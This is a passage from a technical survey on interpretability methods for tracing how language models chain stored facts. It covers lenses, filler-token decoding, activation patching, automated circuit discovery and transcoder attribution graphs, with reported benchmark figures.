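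Swaps worked far better for some kinds of entity than for others. In a test that replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across several questions, country swaps gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. The model may handle small numbers in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words, so the lens may be unreliable for questions like the one about Tesla's age and radon. The lens did work on one arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where it showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers of Opus 4.5.

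To test how much the model depends on these representations in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, but kept the vectors for any token the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from near-perfect to near zero. Scores hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, or on finding an answer in a supplied passage.

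Results on TriviaQA make it less clear that the effect separates chained from simple recall. That test asks trivia questions without answer options, and removing the vectors brought Sonnet 4.5 well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Some trivia questions may involve more than one step, or choosing from a list may be easier without these representations than producing a name. The experiment shows that chaining depends heavily on them, but it doesn't show that a model can recall a single fact without them.

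On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the removal hurt the model's performance much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

### Long names and chance hits

The logit lens and J-lens score single tokens, but many names span several. The recall score of Yang and colleagues uses only the first token of a name, which for John Lennon might be "John", a name he shares with many other performers. For the concept of photosynthesis, the J-lens gives the token "phot".

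Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens, which averages activations from passages that a chosen word would naturally complete. When asked for the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake, the model output "Russian", and swapping the Tchaikovsky template for Beethoven's changed this to "German". Exchanging the J-lens vector for the fragment "tch" with the one for "beeth" did not produce "German". But the template lens needs a list of words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate fact.

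Another problem is that a researcher who checks the top 100 tokens at dozens of layers and positions will find some plausible words by chance. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) control for this by also looking for the bridge of an unrelated fact in the same category. If the question is about the capital of the country with the Sagrada Familia, "Spain" counts only to the extent that it appears more often than the control country. They look for the first token of each main word in a name and discard tokens that two names share.

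Common words may turn up in lens readings more often than rare ones. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found a correlation of 0.66 between token frequency and a term that both lenses add to every reading. In most layers of that small model, the J-lens also ranked the correct answer below hundreds or thousands of other tokens. The J-lens is designed to find intermediate concepts rather than the final answer, so this ranking does not directly test whether it finds bridge entities, but it is a reason to be careful with small models. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that a modified lens recovers more intermediate concepts in larger models but has no advantage in the smallest.

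The outside review expects false positives from the J-lens and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

### Readable but unused

A lens can read the bridge at a position where the model does not use it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens read Texas at "Dallas" and again at the final word, just before Austin appeared there. Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" changed the answer to Sacramento. Across many such questions, swaps at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The model did not use the state or country at the final position, although the lens could read it there.

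The model also uses the bridge at a given position only up to a certain layer. In simpler questions about countries and their capitals, Zahedi and colleagues found that changing the country's vector stopped affecting the answer after about layer 21 of 34, when the relevant information had already moved to later positions. "France" could still be readable from the vector above that layer, even though changing it there would have no effect.

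When they swapped one country for another at its own token, the J-lens directions produced the new capital in 73% of cases, compared with 2% for the logit-lens directions at the same layer. Yang and colleagues had nudged the bridge along what is essentially a logit-lens direction, so their weak second-hop result from 2024 may understate how much the models used the bridge.

A lens can also miss a word that the model is using. On questions about antonyms and translations, swaps with either lens worked at most 7% of the time, while copying the whole vector from a prompt with the new word worked in 80–88% of cases. The vector therefore contained the word in a form the model used, but not in a direction that either lens could find.

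Models also differ in how strengthening an equally readable bridge affects their answers. Ni and Zou had several scripted agents assert a wrong answer to a two-hop question, then examined the activations of models that switched to that answer. In three of four models, the original bridge was still readable more often than the control. Strengthening it restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the bridge was about as readable in Gemma as in one of the Qwen models.

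### Facts decoded from filler tokens

The same methods can show what some models do with filler tokens, the meaningless dots or numbers that raise accuracy on some questions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to add two retrieved facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another task required a true chain, such as finding the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the letter questions from 61% to 70%.

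The logit lens made it possible to follow the sums across a row of dots. The first number was readable from the activations at the early dots and the second from those at later dots, and their total appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got a sum wrong, usually both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, which means the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

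They then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model and subtracted the average reading over all examples to remove tokens that are common across them. They added up the scores and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not see the question. The rates below are for questions the models answered correctly.

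| Hidden values | Model | Among the top two tokens | Among the judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two numbers, both found | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two numbers, both found | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| City or element name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| City or element name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |

Some of the judge's success comes from its own knowledge. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still found both true numbers in 39% of DeepSeek examples. It could have inferred an atomic number from a fragment of "tungsten" in the list, for example. The figures without a judge are therefore a safer measure of what the activations contain.

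The model uses what the lens reads at these positions. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", that differed only in the fact to retrieve. While the model processed one question, they replaced what attention heads could read from the 100 dots with the contents from the other question's run. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For sums of two facts, replacing the contents of only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing them all.

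The Jacobian lens located the values at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, so these results don't depend on which lens is used. Both can miss steps that the model carries out in its attention patterns or in directions that don't correspond to words. Both also require access to the activations, so outside researchers can't use them to check whether Gemini 3 Pro retrieves its facts in the same way when filler raises its scores.

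## How do researchers find the components that cause an answer?

Researchers find the components that cause an answer by altering parts of the model's computation and measuring the effect on the answer. A lens can show that "Lennon" is readable above "Imagine", but not which attention heads and MLP layers wrote the name there or which ones later use it.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that most circuit studies follow. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a metric that measures it, then decides how finely to divide the model. The researcher then runs many interventions to find and remove the parts that don't matter for the behaviour. Different prompts or a different metric can lead to a different circuit for what looks like the same behaviour.

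### Patching one component

Activation patching uses two prompts that usually differ in one entity. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the clean prompt is a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the corrupted prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi. The answers in the paper's data are Marcelo de Sousa and Javier Milei, respectively. Only the name differs between the prompts, so any difference between the activations comes from the person and what the model has retrieved about him.

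Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the procedure into three runs. First, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. Second, the model processes the corrupted prompt. Third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the saved clean version. If the answer moves back towards the clean one, that component carries information that affects the answer.

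The usual metric is the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect of a patch as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt, and 1 after the researcher patches a certain head. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the logit difference lost to the corruption. The effects of different components can add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the computation. For example, a head that carries Portugal to the end of the sentence and a later MLP layer that uses it to look up the president could each restore the full difference, because the MLP layer depends on the head's output.

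Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. The two directions can give different results. If two heads both bring the bridge entity to the last position and either one is enough, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting one removes it.

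Some studies measure the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. A third option is the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original, so it reflects changes in every token's probability.

### Noise, blocked attention and single paths

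Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that needs no second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored one internal vector at a time to its clean value. If P is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* its probability with noise and P*ᵣ its probability with noise and one vector restored, then

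$$\text{total effect} = P - P^*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P^*_r - P^*$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

Meng and colleagues tested whether a restored vector affects the answer through later MLP layers by restoring it while freezing those layers at their noisy outputs. If restoring the vector no longer helps recover the answer, its effect must have gone through those layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) argues that severing connections this way doesn't suppress attention enough, and instead blocks each module's whole output.

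Noise also puts the model in a state that no real text would produce. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts, swapping one subject for another. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was barely noticeable. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On indirect object identification, noise made a head look harmful that earlier work had found helpful. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, but they recommend swaps. I would read any map of fact storage based only on noise with some caution.

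Another method, attention knockout, tests at which layers information moves between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, prevent one position from attending to another by setting the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. They do this for all heads in a window of neighbouring layers and slide the window up the model. In a 48-layer GPT-2, with a window of nine layers, stopping the last position from attending to the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The drop was largest in the middle and upper layers, so that is where information moves from the subject to the last position.

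On the Imagine prompt, a researcher could block attention from "is" to "Imagine" in the same way. The result would show in which layers information moves from "Imagine" to "is", but not whether that information represents Lennon, Ono or just the identity of the song. Information can also travel through any words between the source entity and the end of the prompt, which makes the direct link look less important than it is.

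Patching a head's output affects every later component. Path patching changes that output only along chosen routes, for instance only in the input to one later head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to work backwards from GPT-2 Small's output on indirect object identification. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect what those heads attend to, and so on until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

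Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the method into a test of any hypothesis about routes. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the residual stream. Written out with a separate copy of the input for each path, it is

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If $f_1$ ignores the output of $f_0$, the path through $x_3$ doesn't matter. To test this, researchers feed a different input to $x_3$, keep the original for the other three copies, and check whether the output changes. In a test of a standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, the simplest version explained only 28% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding more paths raised the figure to 49%. Even this well-supported account of a two-layer model without MLPs was incomplete, so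 a simple account of a chain through Lennon needs the same kind of check.

### Corruptions for each hop

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that the corrupted input largely defines the task. This is useful for two-hop questions because different corruptions expose different parts of the chain.

| Change to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" | Bridge entity | Answer | What patching picks out |
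|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Imagine" with "Superstition" | Changes to Stevie Wonder | Changes | Both hops, and any direct link from song to spouse |
| Replace "spouse" with "birthplace" | Still Lennon | Changes to Liverpool | The second hop |
| Shorten to "The performer of Imagine is", then change the song | Becomes the answer | Changes | The first hop |
| Replace "Imagine" with another Lennon song | Still Lennon | Still Ono | Nothing, if the later components only use Lennon |

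The swapped words should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

The first corruption, which Zhao and colleagues use, can't by itself distinguish the bridge route from the direct route, because both depend on the song. It also tends to miss components that process the relations, because both prompts contain "spouse" and "performer". With the second corruption, the components that find Lennon should behave similarly in both runs, so patching them should have little effect.

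Shortening the prompt can mislead researchers, because the model may retrieve a performer differently when the prompt doesn't require a further step. For one chain about the video game Crysis 2, Zhao and colleagues found components active in the two-hop circuit but not in the circuit for its second hop alone. A researcher can instead keep the full prompt and measure the effect on both the bridge entity and the answer. Zhao and colleagues did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 Large on 100 questions. Some heads mainly restored the bridge, others mainly restored the answer, and many did both.

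Researchers can test the second hop alone by supplying the bridge entity directly. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) takes the model's representation of the true bridge from a neutral sentence of the form "This is about" followed by the name, and inserts it where the first hop should have delivered it. If the model then answers correctly, the second hop works and the first hop was at fault. The entity must be inserted early enough for the second hop to use it, because a late insertion has no effect even if the second hop works. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the second hop starts reading the bridge in the middle layers and has finished by about layer 24.

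As with the swap of spider for ant, a patch may change the output by carrying a finished answer instead of the bridge. Researchers can distinguish the two by patching between questions that differ in both the entity and the second relation. For example, they can patch an activation from "The birthplace of the performer of Superstition is" into the Imagine prompt about a spouse. If the activation carries Stevie Wonder, the output should become Wonder's spouse, but if it carries the finished answer, the output should become Saginaw, his birthplace. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) uses crossed swaps to make this distinction in looped language models, whose design Astra reportedly shares in part.

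The most detailed example of step-by-step corruption comes from a task whose facts are in the prompt. *A Implies B* (2024) gives models rules such as "A or B implies C", some truth values and a question. Swapping two rules changes only where the relevant rule is, while changing the question also changes which rule is relevant. The researchers made such changes and patched the parts of each attention head separately. They found heads that locate the rule, move it, process the facts and choose the answer. Stored facts are harder to study this way because they aren't in the prompt to be rearranged, so researchers must find pairs of entities that share one fact and differ in another.

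### Searching all the edges

Exact patching takes one forward pass per edge, and even a Llama model with a billion parameters has almost 400,000 edges. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) was an early attempt to automate the search. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the activation on one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model grows. If the growth is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task where GPT-2 Small completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

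ACDC was slow, and its results depended on what it replaced activations with. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did poorly when it used corrupted activations, but it recovered the circuit perfectly on at least one of them when it used zeros.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead of measuring them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, calculate how the loss responds to a tiny change in each edge and multiply this by the size of the actual change. In the notation that later work uses, the score of the edge from component u to component v is

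$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(x)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the loss (the metric with its sign reversed), and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt x. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

EAP's estimates are rough. When Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, the fit was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. It still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Finding a circuit only requires ranking the important edges above the unimportant ones.

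A worse problem arises when the gradient is zero. Suppose the metric is min(a, 1), where a is an activation that equals 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the metric is flat around a = 3, so the gradient is zero and EAP predicts no effect. Something similar happens when a model's activations contain more than enough evidence for Yoko Ono, so that small changes to that evidence make no difference.

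Averaging the gradient over points between 0 and 3 largely solves this. With five equal steps, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 0.6. Ten steps give 0.9, a hundred give 0.99, and the estimate approaches 1 as the steps get smaller.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, built this idea, called integrated gradients, into EAP. The score in their method, EAP-IG, is

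$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where x and x′ now stand for the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and m is the number of steps, usually five. In the Santos example, the intermediate inputs are blends of the embeddings for the two men's names. The method therefore moves along a line between two inputs, and the activation inside the model need not follow a straight line as it did in the min(a, 1) example. A variant called EAP-IG-activations interpolates the activations themselves, at a higher cost in computation.

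EAP-IG also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. With this loss, every gradient in plain EAP is zero, because the unaltered model's output on the clean prompt is compared with itself and the divergence is already at its minimum.

One of Hanna and colleagues' six tests required GPT-2 Small to use a single stored fact to complete phrases such as "Tirana, the capital of". The EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than the EAP circuits by at least 0.2 at every size. EAP-IG did better because it identified the few dozen most important edges more reliably, not because its estimates were more accurate overall. On indirect object identification, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when using the logit difference as the metric, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

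After scoring the edges, researchers must decide how many to keep. Zhao and colleagues keep a fixed number (4,000 for GPT-2 Large). *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which runs EAP-IG on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, increases the number until the circuit recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes common practice as ranking edges by attribution and then confirming them with real interventions.

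### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores test the finished circuit. Let m(M) be the metric for the full model, m(C) the metric with everything outside circuit C ablated, m(M∖C) the metric with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) the metric with everything ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

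A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing the circuit should eliminate the behaviour.

Studies often report only faithfulness, which can mislead for factual chains because a model may have two routes to Yoko Ono, each sufficient alone. A circuit with only the bridge route or only the direct route would then have a faithfulness near 1. Measuring completeness reveals the missing route, because the model still answers "Yoko Ono" when the researcher ablates either circuit alone.

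Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard. Removing any set K of components from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing alike:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

where F is the average logit difference. Their 26-head circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, and it passed this test for random choices of K. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09. The circuit was missing components that could do much of the work.

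Some components are backups that take over when others are ablated. In the circuit Wang and colleagues studied, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Path patching from each head directly to the logits had shown that the name movers matter a great deal in normal operation, which ablation alone would have missed.

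Attention can hide a component's role even within a single head. A head's weights over positions add up to 1, so if it attends less to one position, it attends more to others. If those positions hold the same information, as the tokens of a long song title might, the head's output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it can make gradients vanish for attention scores that matter. Its method, GIM, adjusts the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

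### What to put in place of an ablated component

Researchers can switch off a component in several ways, and the choice affects all of these scores. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple, but later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant, so the model can break even if the component had no specific role in the task. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, which removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. Counterfactual ablation substitutes the component's output from the matching corrupted prompt.

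Mean ablation can make the components that read the relations in a two-hop question look unnecessary. If every prompt in the set asks for the spouse of a performer, the average still contains "spouse" and "performer", so the ablated model keeps that information. Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem in their own task, where one name always appears twice. They removed the repetition by averaging over sentences with three different names.

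In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the circuits that EAP found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small deviated from the full model by an average of 0.03 with counterfactual ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation. This comparison somewhat favours counterfactual ablation, because the benchmark also uses it to evaluate the circuits. On the small Qwen model, the two deviations were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.18.

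Circuits can also include components unrelated to the behaviour being studied. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits for stripped-down versions of each text, such as its last token alone, and discards the paths that also appear in those. The same comparison might help with factual chains. Paths that also appear for "The spouse of Imagine is" may belong to the direct route.

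### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues tested the main methods on four models and four tasks. Their metric, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness f and 1, over circuits that keep anything from none to all of the edges:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where k is the share of edges in the circuit. Zero is best. A companion metric, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits for improving performance, even beyond that of the full model.

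| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

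EAP-IG did best on average over both metrics. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples. A more basic problem is that it measures edges one at a time, and removing many together can have quite a different effect.

None of the tasks requires a chain of stored facts. The science questions come closest because they draw on the model's knowledge. All the methods did much worse on them than on the indirect-object task, and the multiple-choice format may be part of the reason.

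The metric also barely reflects how well small circuits perform. Circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges take up only a twentieth of the range of k, so a method whose small circuits recovered nothing would score only about 0.05 worse. Researchers studying factual chains usually want circuits of about that size or smaller. Rai and colleagues ran EAP on indirect object identification in GPT-2 and found that the circuit with 5% of the edges recovered just 7% of the model's performance. On prompts with three people instead of two, the same circuit scored −0.62. These results contrast sharply with a CMD of 0.03, though their set-up must differ from the benchmark's in other ways too.

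Several later methods improve on these scores. GIM had the best results on the benchmark when it appeared in 2025, and Arora and colleagues report that RelP is now the best attribution method on it. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones before computing gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction for the curvature that a single gradient misses. It also describes Guided-AP, which makes a few exact patching measurements and uses them to correct the remaining estimates.

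*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a variant, CEAP, whose circuits overlap more from run to run than those of EAP-IG but aren't consistently more faithful. One reason is that both methods score edges while the whole model moves smoothly from the corrupted to the clean input. After most edges are ablated, the remaining ones operate under conditions the scores didn't cover.

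The less accurate of two circuits can get the better faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits against reference circuits. When the references were circuits that people had worked out, the circuit that matched the reference less closely got the better score in 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG, using ordinary counterfactual ablation and KL divergence. Those references may contain mistakes. The error rate for EAP-IG dropped to 2.5% on InterpBench, a set of models that researchers train to implement a known circuit.

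These comparisons include no such reference circuit for two-hop facts, so a researcher can't just choose the method with the highest benchmark score and trust its output. An EAP-IG circuit for the Imagine prompt is better treated as a list of candidate components, which the researcher still has to check by swapping Lennon for another singer at those components.

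## How are the steps traced to individual features and neurons?

A circuit for the Imagine prompt might include the MLP in layer 15, which contains thousands of neurons, but the circuit doesn't show whether those neurons contribute John Lennon, the idea of a spouse or Yoko Ono. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adds that large components play many unrelated roles in different texts, so knowing that one mattered explains little.

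Neurons are small enough units for tracing the steps, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

Researchers have traced the steps in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic train a second network whose units are easier to interpret than neurons. Arora and colleagues keep the neurons and change how they score them. Both groups have traced how a model answers the same two-hop question, about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

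### Replacing MLP layers with sparse features

A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP layer. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but through a much wider layer of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also produces features, but it breaks up the vector at one point in the model, not the computation that leads to the next point. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that this makes circuits hard to trace because each autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, so a researcher can calculate directly how one feature affects another.

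Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations and the imitated MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

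JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for having many active features.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to several layers at once, which shortens the paths a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path in which one Copenhagen feature simply activated the next. The CLT merged all of these Copenhagen features into features in the first layer.

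For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A CLT for an 18-layer research model had a lower error, about 11.5%. Yet when its features replaced that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the model had predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

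### Building and testing an attribution graph

The replacement model changes half the answers, so it is a poor basis for explaining any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct, and it fixes the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original model.

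Once these values are fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

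where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the linear paths from s to t, including paths through attention heads. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, and a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25. The edges are 1.5 and 0.5, the Texas feature's total input is 2, and Dallas supplies three quarters of it.

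A short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. To find the ones that do, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and divide each one by the total input of its target, so that the inputs to any node add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

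Suppose the Austin logit gets 50% of its input from a Texas feature and 10% from a Dallas feature, and the Texas feature gets 60% of its own input from the Dallas feature. The Dallas feature's total influence on the Austin logit is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, most of it through the Texas feature. Keeping only the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

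The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. The researcher labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then groups features that play a similar role on that prompt into a "supernode".

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. The researcher changes the activations of one supernode, often to a negative multiple of their original values, and measures the effect on the other supernodes and on the answer. These experiments hold the edited MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers. Effects inside that range therefore agree with the graph by construction, and the change in the model's answer is better evidence.

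### The Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Several features represent the concept of a capital. Some respond mainly to the English word, and another responds to phrases in many languages. A separate supernode, "say a capital", contains features that promote the names of capitals as output. The "Texas" supernode collects features for various aspects of the state, such as its law and government, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature in the "say Austin" supernode is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but it matters on this prompt because it promotes "Austin" more than any other token.

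In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some contribution from features for "state". In parallel, the capital features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both raise the logit for Austin, partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features. The graph for a single fact can also have parallel paths. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball in particular. The Dallas graph has an extra step because the model must activate the Texas features before it can combine them with "capital".

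Inhibiting the supernodes one at a time mostly had the effects the graph predicted. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, hardly changed "say a capital", and made the model give the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the capital features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features much the same. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

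In a stronger test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state's features for another's. They first traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California and Sacramento where Texas and Austin had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, but for places that weren't US states, the replacement features had to be activated more strongly. One possible reason is that features for a country or a province fit less well into a circuit that normally uses state features.

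The graph also contains positive connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist on this prompt. They don't report how much each contributes to the answer. The swap shows that the route through Texas is strong enough to change the answer, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is weak, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California.

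"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are drawn from those successes. Even in these examples, the graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does.

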